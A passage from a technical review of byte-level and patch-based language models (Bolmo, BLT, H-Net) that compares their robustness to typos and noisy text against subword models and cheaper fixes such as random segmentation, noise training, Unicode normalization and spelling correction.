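Bao and colleagues doubt that Bolmo's method will transfer to other model families without much tuning. They found that learning boundaries while imitating the original model made training unstable, so they separated these steps. Their byte-level model, based on H-Net, first learned to reproduce the original's token embeddings and then its predictions. After that, it learned where to put boundaries. During these stages it read bytes but wrote tokens. A final stage replaced the token output with a byte decoder.

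Converting Llama 3.2 3B in this way took 125 billion bytes of text and lowered its average score on eight benchmarks by 2.9 points. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 56.0% to 51.8%. Converting Qwen 3 4B lowered its average by 2.2 points and its MMLU score from 73.0% to 68.5%. An earlier conversion of Llama 3.2 3B into an H-Net took 189 billion bytes and lowered its average by 3.0 points.

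Much of the drop in Llama's average score came from the final stage. Before that, while the model still wrote tokens, its average was only 1.3 points below the original's after 30 billion bytes of training. Stopping there might therefore be the better choice for someone who mainly wants a model to cope with misspelled input, since typos cause problems when the model reads text.

Marathe and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, trained byte-level models without patches to imitate the predictions of a subword model, Llama 3 8B. This method, called distillation, gives a small model more information than the text alone, because the predictions include the probability of each alternative.

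Llama predicts tokens, but the smaller model needs probabilities for single bytes. Marathe and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word “Tiramisu”, which Llama's tokenizer splits into “T”, “iram” and “isu”. Suppose that after “iram”, Llama gives “isu” a probability of 0.5, and “isk” and “is” 0.125 each. After the bytes “i” and “s”, the next byte could be “u” or “k”. But “is” might also be a complete token, and predicting what follows it takes another run of Llama.

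A simple approximation ignores "is" and gives u a probability of 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. The exact alternative adds an end-of-token marker to the byte vocabulary, so u gets 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%, while k and the marker get 17% each. This method keeps all the probability, and Llama has to process the text only once.

The markers lengthen the sequence, so for the same text the model needs about 31% more computation than a byte-level model without them, and 6.3 times as much as the competing subword model. However, it may reach higher accuracy. Marathe and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that, with unlimited training, the byte-level model would average 52.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for a distilled subword model.

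These figures are extrapolations. According to the curves, the byte-level model would need 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs to reach the subword model's limit, about six times the compute needed to train on a trillion bytes, the largest amount in the experiments. Distillation into plain bytes is therefore a way to get better results from a small model and a limited amount of text, but it does not reduce the compute needed to run the model.

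Bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text, can make byte-level models look more useful than they are. In Marathe and colleagues' experiments at about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, all the byte-level models scored better on this measure than a subword model with ordinary training, but did worse on the benchmarks.

### H-Nets at a larger scale

Cartesia's results from October 2026 are the strongest so far for byte-level models trained from scratch. The company trained a series of subword Transformers of increasing size and compared them with H-Nets that had one stage of patches. The H-Nets needed as little as a fifth to a third of the computation to get equally good results. Cartesia describes the comparison as carefully controlled and attributes the gain entirely to the learned boundaries.

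It then trained a larger H-Net with two stages of patches. This model matched or outperformed an open-source Transformer with three billion parameters, using about a tenth of the computation and training data.

The tenfold figure is weaker evidence about patches than the controlled comparison, because the two models behind it differ in more ways. One is a model with two levels of learned patches that Cartesia trained recently, and the other is an existing subword model trained separately. Better data and training methods can improve a model of any design, so they may account for some of the saving. Cartesia also has an interest in the success of H-Nets.

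Still, even the smaller gain would be a large advance on earlier H-Nets. On 22 tasks tested by Minixhofer and colleagues, two H-Nets with 1.27 and 1.60 billion parameters averaged 52.5% and 53.2%. The subword model OLMo 2 1B, with 1.48 billion, averaged 58.3%, and the Bolmo model made from it averaged 58.2%. A developer who already has a good subword model can therefore use byteification to make a byte-level model with most of its abilities. For a developer starting from scratch, Cartesia's controlled comparison suggests that a model with learned patches may now need less compute to train.

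## Noise tests of models that group bytes into patches

Grouping bytes into patches saves most of the computation that a plain byte-level model requires, but it weakens the original argument for reading bytes. A typo leaves nearly all of a plain byte-level model's input vectors unchanged. In a patch-based model, the global model receives one vector per patch, and a typo can change where the patches begin and end, much as it changes where a tokenizer splits text.

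### How an edit moves a boundary

The simplest rule to work through is SpaceByte's, which starts a new patch after each space:

| Text | Byte edits | Patches | Patch edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor is in | 0 | “The ”, “doctor ”, “is ”, “in” | 0 |
| The dotor is in | 1 | “The ”, “dotor ”, “is ”, “in” | 1 |
| The doc tor is in | 1 | “The ”, “doc ”, “tor ”, “is ”, “in” | 2 |
| The doctoris in | 1 | “The ”, “doctoris ”, “in” | 2 |
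| The docto ris in | 2 | “The ”, “docto ”, “ris ”, “in” | 2 |

A missing letter changes a single patch, whereas the toy tokenizer with five merges replaced “doctor” with three other tokens. Changes to spaces matter more, because an inserted space splits a patch in two and a deleted one joins two patches into a unit that the global model has probably never received before. Antspeak, which turns a text into capitals separated by spaces, is the extreme case. It turns the example's four patches into 13, one for each letter.

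A changed patch may still do less harm than a changed token. The model computes a patch's vector from its bytes instead of looking it up in a table, so “dotor ” can get a vector close to that of “doctor ”. The decoder also receives the encoder's byte vectors directly. But the global model, which does most of the computation, still has to process the changed patches.

BLT's patch boundaries can move even when the spaces stay in place. BLT starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, and almost any continuation is hard to predict after an odd beginning such as “dcot”. The rest of the word may therefore break into several patches. This could help, because the global model runs once more on the garbled word for each extra patch.

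An edit can also affect later patch boundaries, because the small model's predictions depend on the preceding text. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed that patches became longer in repetitive text, where the small model had already processed the same wording, so a typo in the first copy of a phrase could change how BLT divides the second. For their largest model, they cleared the small model's context at each line break, which confines such effects to one line.

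### One edit, several vectors

BLT and Bolmo add information to each byte's vector that depends on the bytes before it. This makes the vectors more useful, but one edit then changes several of them.

At each position, BLT looks up seven vectors: one for the byte itself and one for each group of the last three to eight bytes. Replacing a byte changes all seven vectors at that position. It also changes some at each of the next seven positions, because groups there still include the replaced byte. The total number of changed vectors is

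7 + 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 34

In a plain byte-level model, changing one byte would change the vector at only one position. In a model that also has vectors for groups of bytes, the change affects later positions too. If “doctor” becomes “doxtor”, the final r keeps its own vector and the one for “tor”, but it loses those for “ctor”, “octor”, “doctor” and two longer groups. The new groups get their vectors from the same hash table and may share them with unrelated strings. The change affects the vectors at no more than eight positions, however long the word is.

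Bolmo adds the vector of the longest subword token that ends at each byte. If its vocabulary consisted of the single letters and the toy tokenizer's “do”, “ct”, “doct”, “or” and “doctor”, the t in “doctor” would get the vector for “doct” and the r the one for “doctor”. With the c deleted, the t would get only “t” and the r only “or”. The added vector would change at two of the five remaining letters, and the model would lose the vector for “doctor”, its most direct clue to the word. An edit can change the added vectors only within the length of the longest token.

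### Measuring what a model keeps

Most noise tests of patch-based models use HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short opening text. Pagnoni and colleagues made noisy versions of it with the five kinds of noise from the ByT5 paper, at about the same rates. They put the noise in the opening text, in the continuations or in both, and averaged the results.

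Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, the paper that introduced H-Net, summarise such results in a robustness score. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so they subtract this from both results:

robustness score = 100 × (noisy accuracy − 0.25) / (clean accuracy − 0.25)

Llama 3.2 3B, for example, answered 73.76% of the clean questions correctly and 54.10% of the noisy ones, according to Bao and colleagues. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives a score of 100 × 0.2910 / 0.4876, or 59.68, which means the model kept about 60% of its accuracy above guessing. The relative accuracy drop would be only 0.27, because that measure includes correct guesses.

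A weak model can get a misleadingly good robustness score, so the accuracies matter too. In one of Hwang and colleagues' comparisons, a plain byte-level Transformer answered 30.7% of the noisy questions correctly and a subword model 30.9%. Neither would be of much use on noisy text. Yet the byte-level model's robustness score was 36.9 and the subword model's was 20.2, because the byte-level model had reached only 40.5% on clean text and so had less accuracy to lose.

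### Models trained from scratch

Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT and a subword model with Llama 3's design on the same trillion tokens of text. Both have about eight billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They also tested Llama 3.1, a subword model of the same size trained on 16 times as much text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Llama 3 design | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
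| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Antspeak | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Missing letters | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Random case | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Repeated letters | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| Capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Average with noise | 56.9 | 65.1 | 64.3 |

BLT leads the model trained on the same text by 8 points on average. (The paper's table gives BLT's average as 64.3, the same as Llama 3.1's, but BLT's five results average 65.1, which fits the 8-point lead the paper states.) The robustness scores work out to 59 for the Llama 3 design, 72 for BLT and 71 for Llama 3.1.

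This is the strongest result in favour of patches, since the models are large and were trained on the same text. Reading bytes again helped less when letters were missing. Missing letters lowered BLT's score by 22.4 points and the subword model's by 25.3, so BLT avoided only about a ninth of the subword model's loss, compared with almost half for capitals.

BLT had an advantage at test time because it used more computation per text than in training. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 for the benchmarks because this improved the results, and the lower threshold produces more patches.

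Llama 3.1's results also suggest that longer training can give a subword model most of the same robustness. Its training data may have been better as well as larger, so the 16-fold difference isn't an exact measure of how much more data a subword model needs. But anyone choosing between the finished models would see hardly any difference between BLT and Llama 3.1 on noisy text.

Hwang and colleagues tested smaller models, with 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text, mostly clean educational web pages, and used about the same computation per byte. One H-Net splits the text after spaces by a fixed rule, while the other H-Nets learn where to split it in one or two stages.

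| Noise | Subword | H-Net, cuts after spaces | H-Net, one stage | H-Net, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Antspeak | 31.6 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Missing letters | 30.7 | 33.2 | 32.7 | 34.7 |
| Random case | 28.0 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Repeated letters | 28.5 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 33.0 |
| Capitals | 43.0 | 60.7 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Robustness score | 22.2 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 42.8 |

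The H-Nets' scores are nearly twice the subword model's, but about four-fifths of the two-stage model's lead in noisy accuracy comes from the tests with random case and capitals. Neither change adds or removes spaces, so these two tests give little evidence about whether moving boundaries does harm. On antspeak, which moves almost every boundary, all four models scored close to chance, with the subword model very slightly ahead.

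A set of smaller models in the same paper shows the effect of grouping more clearly. The plain byte-level Transformer scored 36.9 and a version of MambaByte 34.5, while H-Nets with learned patches scored 37.2 with one stage and 39.0 with two. Grouping bytes therefore didn't noticeably reduce robustness. The H-Nets also got 36 to 38% of the noisy questions right, compared with 31% for the two models without patches, mainly because they were better models to begin with.

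A model with fixed patches of six bytes answered 31.2% of the questions with missing letters correctly, about the same as the one-stage H-Net's 31.1%, even though a missing letter moves every later patch boundary in the fixed-patch model. One possible reason is that fixed patches cut common words at every possible place during training, so the model has to learn to recognise them however they are cut. But both results are so close to 25% that this test could easily miss a real difference.

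*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking* has the same problem. In this May 2026 paper, researchers at Fujitsu trained an H-Net whose target patch length rises from 5 to 6.5 bytes during training. This model, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 31.6% under noise, compared with 30.8% for an H-Net with a fixed target and 27.7% for a subword model with 1.5 billion parameters. About half of its lead over the subword model comes from capitals.

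The subword model was also a weak baseline. It scored only 49.0% on clean HellaSwag, while the smaller subword model that Hwang and colleagues trained on text from the same collection scored 58.0%. The four-point lead is therefore weak evidence that patches help, and the 0.8-point difference between the two H-Nets is too small to show that adjusting the patch length does.

### Converted models

Bao and colleagues found no such advantage when they converted Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B into byte-level H-Nets. They tested each converted model twice, first when it took bytes as input but still produced tokens, and again after the final stage, when it also produced bytes.

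| Noise | Llama | Llama student, writes tokens | Llama student, writes bytes | Qwen | Qwen student, writes tokens | Qwen student, writes bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| Antspeak | 46.6 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 59.9 | 57.0 | 45.5 |
| Missing letters | 52.0 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Random case | 53.8 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 59.3 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
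| Repeated letters | 49.1 | 48.7 | 43.2 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 42.4 |
| Capitals | 69.1 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| Robustness score | 59.68 | 59.06 | 55.41 | 68.29 | 65.83 | 53.38 |

The Llama student that wrote tokens roughly matched the original, and the other three students did worse. Qwen's score fell from 68.29 to 65.83 in the student that wrote tokens, and to 53.38 after the final stage. The students that wrote tokens did better under all five kinds of noise, so stopping before the final stage is clearly better for noisy input. But even these students were no better overall than the models they came from.

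Bao and colleagues found that the students consistently placed boundaries just before a space. They argue that this makes the students fragile, because antspeak makes them cut after every letter and missing spaces leave them without usable boundaries.

To break this habit, they trained the boundary predictor on text without any spaces. This hardly changed accuracy on clean text and raised the Llama student's accuracy with missing letters from 52.3% to 54.0%, but its robustness score rose only to 59.39. They also tried penalising the predictor for cutting at spaces. The gap between clean and noisy accuracy then shrank from 19.6 points to 14.5, but only because clean accuracy fell more (from 72.90% to 58.50%) than noisy accuracy did (from 53.3% to 44.1%). The robustness score fell to 56.85.

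Training on noisy text worked better. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and the student that outputs tokens on noisy HellaSwag examples for ten passes through the data. The student's robustness score rose to 69.93 and Llama's to 68.72. On antspeak, the student reached 56.1% accuracy, while Llama reached 46.6%, no better than before. This accounts for the whole difference in their accuracy on noisy text. Both averaged just under 60% on the other four kinds of noise, and Llama was ahead on missing letters, random case and repeated letters.

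Training on antspeak had likewise helped ByT5 far more than mT5. But ByT5 had also done much better than mT5 after training on random case, and the Llama student did not.

### Why the results differ

Cutting at spaces can't fully explain why the students did worse than BLT and the H-Nets. The one-stage H-Net also cuts mostly at spaces, and the H-Net that does so by rule had a slightly higher robustness score. The results for single kinds of noise don't fit this explanation well either. On that explanation, antspeak and missing letters should cause the most trouble, but the Llama student that outputs tokens did better than Llama on both. Its largest loss was on capitals, which leave the spaces where they are.

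Still, the same boundaries may do more harm in a converted model. An H-Net trained from scratch learns to work with its own patches, but Bao and colleagues trained the students' global model with the original tokenizer's boundaries, then froze that model while the boundary predictor learned to imitate the tokenizer. Whenever the predictor gets a boundary wrong, the global model receives a patch it was not trained on.

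This could explain the result on capitals. A tokenizer might cut “DOCTOR” into “DO” and “CTOR”, and the student's encoder learned to produce a matching vector at the end of each piece. If the predictor cuts only before the space, the global model gets the vector for “CTOR” but not the one for “DO”.

Wrong boundaries lower scores even on clean text. The Qwen student scored 71.9% on the knowledge test MMLU with the tokenizer's own boundaries and 66.8% when it predicted them. On HellaSwag the difference was smaller, 73.6% against 72.5%. Repeating this comparison on noisy text would show how much of the loss from noise comes from the boundaries.

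The training objective may matter more, because the students learned to imitate the original model. When “dotor” occurred in the training text, the encoder was trained to match the vectors for the fragments the tokenizer split it into, so the student learned to treat the misspelling much as the original model does. This would explain why the students that write tokens are so close to the originals. BLT and the H-Nets learned from the text itself, without imitating a subword model.

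The original models also had far more training than the students' new parts, which saw 30 billion bytes before the final stage. Llama 3.1's results show that long training can make a subword model fairly robust, and Qwen's score of 68.29 is not far below BLT's 72. But the difference in training is a weaker explanation for Llama 3.2 3B, whose score of 59.68 left plenty of room for improvement.

The further loss in the final stage seems to come from the new byte decoder. The Llama student's score fell from 59.06 to 48.46 when Bao and colleagues trained only the decoder and the step that feeds it, then rose to 55.41 when they trained all parts together. They suggest that the final stage may have made the boundaries more fragile, but the boundary predictor had not changed when the score fell. The decoder had learned only from ordinary web text, whereas the noise test requires it to judge garbled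 continuations, so longer or noisier training might recover more of the loss.

The two groups of results are therefore compatible. A model trained on bytes from the start can become more robust than a subword model trained on the same text. Converting a subword model mostly preserves its robustness, but may lose some of it.

### Spelling knowledge and robustness

Bolmo is another converted model, and its best-known advantage over the original is in spelling. The CUTE benchmark tests models on the letters within words, with tasks such as spelling a word or swapping two letters. Minixhofer and colleagues report that Bolmo 7B scored 78.6% on CUTE, while the original, Olmo 3 7B, scored 56.9%.

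Part of this lead comes from training on 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises, chosen not to overlap with the test. Three other byte-level models of similar size scored between 50.8% and 54.2%, lower than Olmo 3. But Bolmo stayed ahead when Minixhofer and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on the same data, so reading bytes helped too.

Pagnoni and colleagues don't mention any such exercises, but they found a large advantage for BLT, which scored 54.1% on CUTE, compared with 27.5% for the subword model trained on the same text. Results varied widely by task. BLT spelled 99.9% of words correctly and the subword model 1.1%, but on inserting a letter they scored only 7.6% and 7.5%.

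Spelling a word requires a model to report its letters exactly, which is a different skill from robustness, the ability to understand the word even when some of its letters are wrong.

The results show that a model can be robust to noise and still do poorly on CUTE. Llama 3.1 was almost as robust as BLT on HellaSwag but scored only 20.0% on CUTE. It got 0% on several CUTE tasks, including one with only two possible answers, so its low score may be partly due to answers in the wrong format. The H-Nets were far more robust than the subword model trained on the same text. But in tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, H-Nets of the same size scored 17.4% and 24.2% on CUTE, while the subword model OLMo 2 1B scored 27.5%.

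Bolmo's CUTE score is therefore little evidence of how well it copes with typos, and its main results include no test on noisy text. Like the students trained by Bao and colleagues, Bolmo got its global model and its boundaries from a subword model. But Bolmo's parts trained together on about 173 billion bytes, while the students' whole final stage used 95 billion. Bolmo's global model therefore had longer to adapt to its new input. Running Bolmo and Olmo 3 on the same noisy version of HellaSwag would show whether that was enough.

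## Cheaper ways to make subword models robust

Llama 3.1 uses subword tokens, but it handled noisy text about as well as the byte-level model BLT. Developers may therefore get much of a byte-level model's robustness without longer sequences or a new network design. The options include changing the training, cleaning the text before it reaches the model, building token vectors from bytes and using a larger model.

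### Random segmentation in training

A subword model is normally trained on only one segmentation of each word. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced in 2020, varies the segmentation during training. Whenever a learned merge could apply, the tokenizer skips it with a set probability.

The toy tokenizer from earlier builds “doctor” with the merges d+o, c+t, do+ct, o+r and doct+or. If it skips d+o, it can't apply do+ct or doct+or either, because both depend on “do”. It still applies c+t and o+r, so the model receives “d”, “o”, “ct” and “or”. The next time the word comes up, the tokenizer may skip o+r instead, which leaves “doct”, “o” and “r”. This trains the model to recognise “doctor” from fragments. After training, the developer switches the skipping off, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

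The skipping probability is hard to set because one skipped merge can block several others. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) applied BPE-dropout 50,000 times to a 15-word English sentence, using Llama 3's tokenizer. BPE-dropout made an average of 0.75 extra cuts at a skipping probability of 10% and 22.4 at 50%, where single runs ranged from 6 to 44.

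Other methods let the developer choose the number of cuts. StochasTok starts from the usual tokens, picks one at random, replaces it with two shorter vocabulary entries that spell the same text, and repeats this as often as required. Because each step splits a token into two vocabulary entries, StochasTok can't produce every segmentation. For example, it can't split “revolution” into “re”, “vol” and “ution” if neither “revol” nor “volution” is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore developed Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all segmentations with a given number of cuts.

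Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in “o”. They then tested it on correctly spelled questions, split into tokens in the usual way and at random.

| Segmentation in fine-tuning | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, one extra cut per ten tokens | 94.8% | 83.1% |
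| StochasTok, one extra cut per token | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Uniform-K, one extra cut per ten tokens | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Uniform-K, one extra cut per token | 94.8% | 97.6% |

Random segmentation in fine-tuning removed the whole loss without lowering ordinary accuracy. It also helped against an attacker who searched for the worst segmentation. That attack lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to 6.1%, but a Uniform-K model's only to 69.6%. The attacker has to submit token numbers rather than text, however, because a service's own tokenizer segments any text a user types.

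These tests leave the spelling correct. For strong models reading English, changed segmentation seems to cause less than a fifth of the loss from typos, so making a model fully robust to it would still leave most of that loss. Training on fragments may also help a model read misspelled words, but there is little direct evidence. Steger and colleagues pretrained two models with 50 million parameters, one on the usual tokens and one with an extra random split for every two tokens, and tested both on TokSuite's questions. With random splits, accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on questions typed with wrong keys and from 35% to 50% on historical spellings, but fell from 59% to 41% on contractions and from 37.5% to 36.2% overall. The figures for wrong keys are consistent with 12 and 17 right answers out of 41, so the result for any single category is weak evidence.

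Random segmentation throughout pretraining also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 53.1 instead of 29.8. Part of the increase is because the model assigns some probability to unusual tokens that it never has to produce. Fine-tuning can avoid this by randomly segmenting only the question and leaving the answer in its usual tokens.

### Training on noisy text

Training on misspelled text exposes a model to wrong letters as well as broken tokens. It made Llama 3.2 3B clearly more robust in the experiment by Bao and colleagues, but Tao and colleagues got more mixed results.

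Tao and colleagues continued training a set of text-generating models on noisy text, adjusting only the upper layers. This cut the shift in next-token probabilities at 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with missing words also lowered the shift to 0.17, so practice with misspellings can't be the whole explanation. They report no comparison with equally long training on clean text, which might have had some of the same effect. A smaller shift also doesn't guarantee better answers, since a model that ignored its input would show no shift at all.

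They measured accuracy in a separate experiment by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to sort news stories by topic and classify film reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on clean examples and, after the arrow, on examples with character noise.

| Model and task | Clean test | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news stories | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
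| 1.5B, film reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
| 7B, news stories | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| 7B, film reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

Tao and colleagues emphasise the last row, the best of the four cases, where noise training added 5, 6 and 19 points without lowering the score on clean text. Averaged over all four cases, noise training lowered scores by 1.5 points on clean text and raised them by only 0.5 points at 10% noise, but by 10.5 points at 30%. At 30% noise, a five-letter word has only a 17% chance of keeping all its letters, so the large gains apply to text far more garbled than ordinary typing.

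Noise training also helped a sentence-embedding model based on BERT. Half of its training pairs matched a sentence with a misspelled copy of itself. At 10% character noise, the model kept 59% of its clean-text score, compared with 52% without noise training, though its score on clean text fell slightly. CANINE kept 70% without noise training, but its contrastive training used different data, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

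Further training can also damage a finished model. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of a model on noisy text, robustness seemed to improve, but accuracy on tasks fell almost to zero. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented this, but the gain on film reviews was then only 5 to 8 points. Training on random noise also gives little protection against an attacker, as the HotFlip experiments showed.

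### Unicode normalization

A program can also repair text before it reaches the tokenizer. For example, Unicode can write é as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent. The two look the same, but in UTF-8 the first is the bytes 195 and 169, and the second is 101, 204 and 129. Unicode normalization converts such variants to a single form. The form called NFC uses the combined character where there is one, and NFD uses the separate parts, but both leave the text looking the same to a reader.

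A third form, NFKC, also replaces many styled characters with plain ones, so ⓟ becomes p. XGLM's tokenizer applies it, which explains that model's small loss on styled text in TokSuite. More detailed results from Altıntaş and colleagues show how much depends on the style:

| Style | XGLM | Bytes | Mean of all fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script letters | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Full-width letters | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
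| Superscripts and subscripts | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Letters in circles or brackets | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Added accents | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Hyphens between letters | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Upside-down letters | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

NFKC works only where Unicode lists a character as a variant of a plain one. Upside-down text uses unrelated characters, such as the phonetic symbol ʎ for y, and NFKC leaves these unchanged. It also leaves a Cyrillic о in an English word unchanged, because that is a separate letter from the Latin o.

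Normalization takes hardly any computation and would work just as well in front of a byte-level model, but it discards information. NFKC turns 10² into 102, and a model whose tokenizer applies it can't write the superscript either. XGLM's tokenizer also reduces tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, which destroys the indentation that a Python program needs. It removes or replaces invisible characters too, some of which matter in Farsi.

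NFKC suits a spam filter better than a general assistant because the filter can classify a normalized copy of a message and deliver the original. An assistant may need the original text to calculate with 10² or return a program intact.

### Spelling correction

According to Tao and colleagues, spelling correction and text normalization are still the most common defences in commercial systems. A simple corrector looks up every word in a dictionary. If a word is missing, the corrector lists the dictionary words within one or two edits and chooses the most probable. When the choice is right, the tokenizer produces the tokens for the correctly spelled word, and the model needs no retraining.

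The intended word isn't always obvious. “Dotor” is one edit away from “doctor”, but also from “donor”, “motor” and “rotor”. A corrector that uses the neighbouring words will do better than one that uses only word frequency, but it is itself a small language model and needs its own computation.

A dictionary also can't detect a mistake that produces another real word, such as “weak” for “week”, or a number with swapped digits. A corrector may change correct text, for example by turning the surname Smyth into Smith, or break a program by adding an e to “creat”, the name of a Unix function. Once a wrong correction has replaced the original spelling, the language model can no longer use the context to work out what the writer meant. Skipping code and capitalised words avoids some of this damage but leaves their typos uncorrected.

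Tao and colleagues expect correction to help most in search systems that use sentence embeddings. They tested nine embedding models on a search benchmark of scientific claims. With 10% character noise in the queries, the models kept 56 to 77% of their ranking quality, compared with 92 to 97% when a tenth of the words were missing. Text-generating models are less sensitive to wrong letters, so they gain less from correction. Correctors are a weak defence against attackers, since they stopped the Charmer attack only when it was restricted.

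### Token vectors built from bytes

An ordinary embedding table holds no information about spelling, so “doctor” and “doctors” start training with unrelated vectors. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, replaces the input table with a calculation:

1. Take a grid with a row for each of the 256 byte values and a column for each position in a token.
2. For each byte of the token, put a 1 where its value and its position meet, then scale the grid according to the token's length.
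3. Multiply the result by a learned matrix, which gives a vector of the width the model needs.

Before the last step, two tokens are similar to the extent that they have the same bytes in the same positions. "Doctor" and "doctors" share six bytes, which gives a cosine similarity of 6 / √(6 × 7), or 0.93. "Compute" and "commute" reach 0.86, although their meanings have little in common. Shravan acknowledges that the later layers have to separate such pairs.

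The tokenizer hasn't changed, so the sequence stays as short as before, but a typo still breaks up the word. The toy tokenizer cuts “dotor” into “do”, “t” and “or”, so the model receives three tokens instead of the one for “doctor”. Letter positions start again in each token. The grid for “do” has a similarity of 0.58 to the grid for “doctor”, but the grids for “t” and “or” have a similarity of 0, because “doctor” has a d in first place and an o in second.

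The measured benefit is modest. Shravan trained small GPT-2 models, which have 124 million parameters in their standard form, with and without the new vectors. He then tested them on 110 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt containing a typo and one without. The most probable next token stayed the same in 55.5% of pairs with the new vectors and 47.3% with an ordinary table. This difference of nine pairs could be due to chance, and it doesn't show whether the predictions were right.

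The calculation removes 91 to 94% of the trainable parameters on the input side, and in Shravan's larger models it took at most 0.24% of the training step time. But small models often use one table for both input and output, which is impossible here, so they would still need an output table of the same size, plus the learned matrix. The method also changes the input layer, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished model.

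Another approach keeps the trained network and changes only how a program reads its predictions. Phan and colleagues (2025) showed how to calculate exact single-byte probabilities from a subword model's token probabilities. When Altıntaş and colleagues applied this method to their model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, the average drop fell from 0.26 to 0.17, as low as TokenMonster's. However, accuracy on the original questions fell from 0.86 to 0.65. Multiplying accuracy by the share kept after the questions were altered gives about 64% correct answers on altered questions without the method and 54% with it. Evaluating 40 questions with the method also took several hours instead of the usual minutes.

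### Larger models

In TokSuite, the larger models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer coped better with English noise, although the average drop hardly changed. The separate categories show where else size helped:

| Parameters | Original accuracy | Spelling and grammar, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
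| 1 billion | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 7 billion | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Increasing model size also nearly halved the loss from noise in other languages but made no difference on styled characters. The average includes both, so it hides the improvement on typos. The larger models also started from higher accuracy, so the share of altered questions answered correctly rose with size, from about 58% to 64% and then 73%.

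Longer training seems to help as well. Qwen3-8B had an average drop of 0.11, half that of the seven-billion-parameter model in the table. Even on styled characters, it lost only 0.30. Its training differed in data and methods as well as length, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Qwen3-14B, a larger commercial model, did no better, with a drop of 0.13.

Other evidence on size is mixed. Altıntaş and colleagues cite *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), by Chai and colleagues, which found that larger models are less sensitive to typos but not immune. Tao and colleagues found that character noise shifted predictions more in the larger models of one instruction-tuned family, Qwen2.5, by 0.31 with 3 billion parameters and 0.36 with 72 billion. But they measured changes in probabilities, and a more confident model can show a larger change without giving more wrong answers. The accuracy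 results are the better guide for someone who needs correct answers, and they favour larger models.

Going from one billion parameters to seven takes about seven times as much computation per token, somewhat more than the factor of 5.5 for reading a 2,000-token text as plain bytes. In TokSuite, the larger size reduced the loss from noise in English text far more than reading bytes did. The larger model also improves at everything else, so a developer with that much computation to spare would gain more from a larger model than from plain bytes, at least for English.

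### Benefits and costs side by side

The figures in this table show what each method can do, but they come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last two rows repeat results from earlier sections for comparison.

| Method | Measured benefit | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random segmentation in fine-tuning | Removed a loss of 29.8 points from unusual cuts in correct text | Some extra training, nothing in use | Wrong and missing letters |
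| Training on noisy text | 0.5 points on average at 10% noise, 10.5 at 30% | Extra training, 1.5 points of clean accuracy on average | Edits chosen by an attacker |
| Unicode normalization (NFKC) | Drop of 0.11 on styled text, against a mean of 0.53 | Hardly any computation, but 10² becomes 102 | Typos, look-alike letters from other alphabets |
| Spelling correction | Restores the usual tokens when the correction is right | An extra program and a dictionary for each language | Mistakes that form real words, names, code |
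| Token vectors built from bytes | Same top prediction after a typo in 55.5% of cases instead of 47.3% | A new input layer and a separate output table | Words still break into different tokens |
| Seven billion parameters instead of one | Drop under English noise of 0.09 instead of 0.15 | About seven times the computation | Styled characters |
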